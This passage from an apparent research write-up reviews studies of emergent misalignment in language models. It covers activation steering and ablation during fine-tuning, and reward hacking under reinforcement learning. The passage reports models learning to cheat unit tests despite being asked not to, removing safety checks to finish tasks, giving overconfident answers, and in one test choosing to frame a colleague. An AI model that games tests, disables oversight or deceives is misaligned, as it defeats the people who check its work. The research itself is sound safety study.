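| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2 | 49.7 | 15.5–19.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.2 | 28.4 | 12.0 |

The figures for no steering and steering away are averages over three seeds, and misalignment rose in every seed. Random directions of the same length never raised it, so the direction itself caused the rise, not the disturbance to training.

The model probably learns to compensate for the steering. Suppose the training data favours an activation 2 units along the misaligned direction, and steering subtracts 3. The model must then learn to push 5 units to reach the same point, and it still pushes 5 units after the developer removes the steering. Preventative steering has the opposite effect because it adds the misaligned direction during training, so the model learns to push less in that direction.

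Blocking the misaligned direction worked better on insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt removed the direction from the activations during LoRA training, the same idea as concept-ablation fine-tuning, and misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.62%, compared with 4.38% when they removed a random direction. They attribute the opposite outcomes to the direction being a shortcut the model can do without for insecure code, but part of the solution for medical advice.

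However, the two experiments also used different interventions, which could explain much of the contrast. A model can offset a fixed subtraction by learning a larger component along the direction, but this doesn't work against a projection, which removes the component whatever its size. Projecting out the direction during the medical training would show which explanation is right.

### From insecure code to reward hacking

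The experiments that varied the size of an update all used supervised training on worked answers, so they don't show whether a small update makes a model more or less likely to find a hack. They are relevant to whether a model that has learned to cheat on one task might then cheat only on that task or become less trustworthy in general.

Training on a reward can produce emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance or secure coding. Training on several of these subjects made the model broadly misaligned, although it received only a score for each answer and never saw a malicious example. This supports the idea that selecting the trait takes little information.

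Ordinary reward hacking had a milder effect. A version of o3-mini had learned to cheat on unit tests about 80% of the time, and a GPT-4o model had been fine-tuned on examples of such cheating. Both scored 0% on the main misalignment test. But they were more likely than models that had not learned to cheat to give confident answers to questions that required tools they lacked, and to remove safety checks when that helped with their task.

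The UK AI Security Institute found that misalignment was similarly uneven across tests in models trained with low-rank adapters. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, used reinforcement learning to train four open models on programming problems with three known loopholes. When the prompt described the loopholes but asked the models not to exploit them, all four still learned to do so under most settings. The most misaligned of these models scored between 4.0% and 6.4% for overall misalignment, mostly because of high rates on one or two tests. In a second setup, where the models learned about the loopholes from synthetic documents, one model reached 65% on a test of whether it would frame a colleague but only 2.5% on Betley and colleagues' questions.

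Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model can simply memorize three hacks, but that with many different hacks, it would be easier to learn a general habit of seeking reward. This is the argument from scarcity applied to reward hacking, except that the task demands more capacity instead of the adapter having less. If this is right, a small adapter trained in an environment with many loopholes would be more likely to acquire the general habit than a fully fine-tuned model. Their experiments don't test this prediction, because they included only three loopholes and no fully fine-tuned models for comparison.

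There are reasons to doubt that the contrast seen with insecure code would carry over to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning provides far less information than worked answers do, so even a small adapter has more capacity than it needs. Cheating on a test is also more openly dishonest than an unmarked security flaw, so the results may be closer to those for medical advice, where the two methods were similar. However, adapters did the most harm when they had only partly learned the task, and a reinforcement learning run on hard problems may stay at that stage for a long time.

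Researchers could settle this with little extra work by using the LeetCode environment with the replaceable tests. They would train Qwen3-4B and a larger model with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, then give every finished model Betley and colleagues' questions and some opportunities to disable oversight. They would need to compare models that hack equally often, because a model that never learned the hack can't show whether hacking spreads to other misbehaviour.
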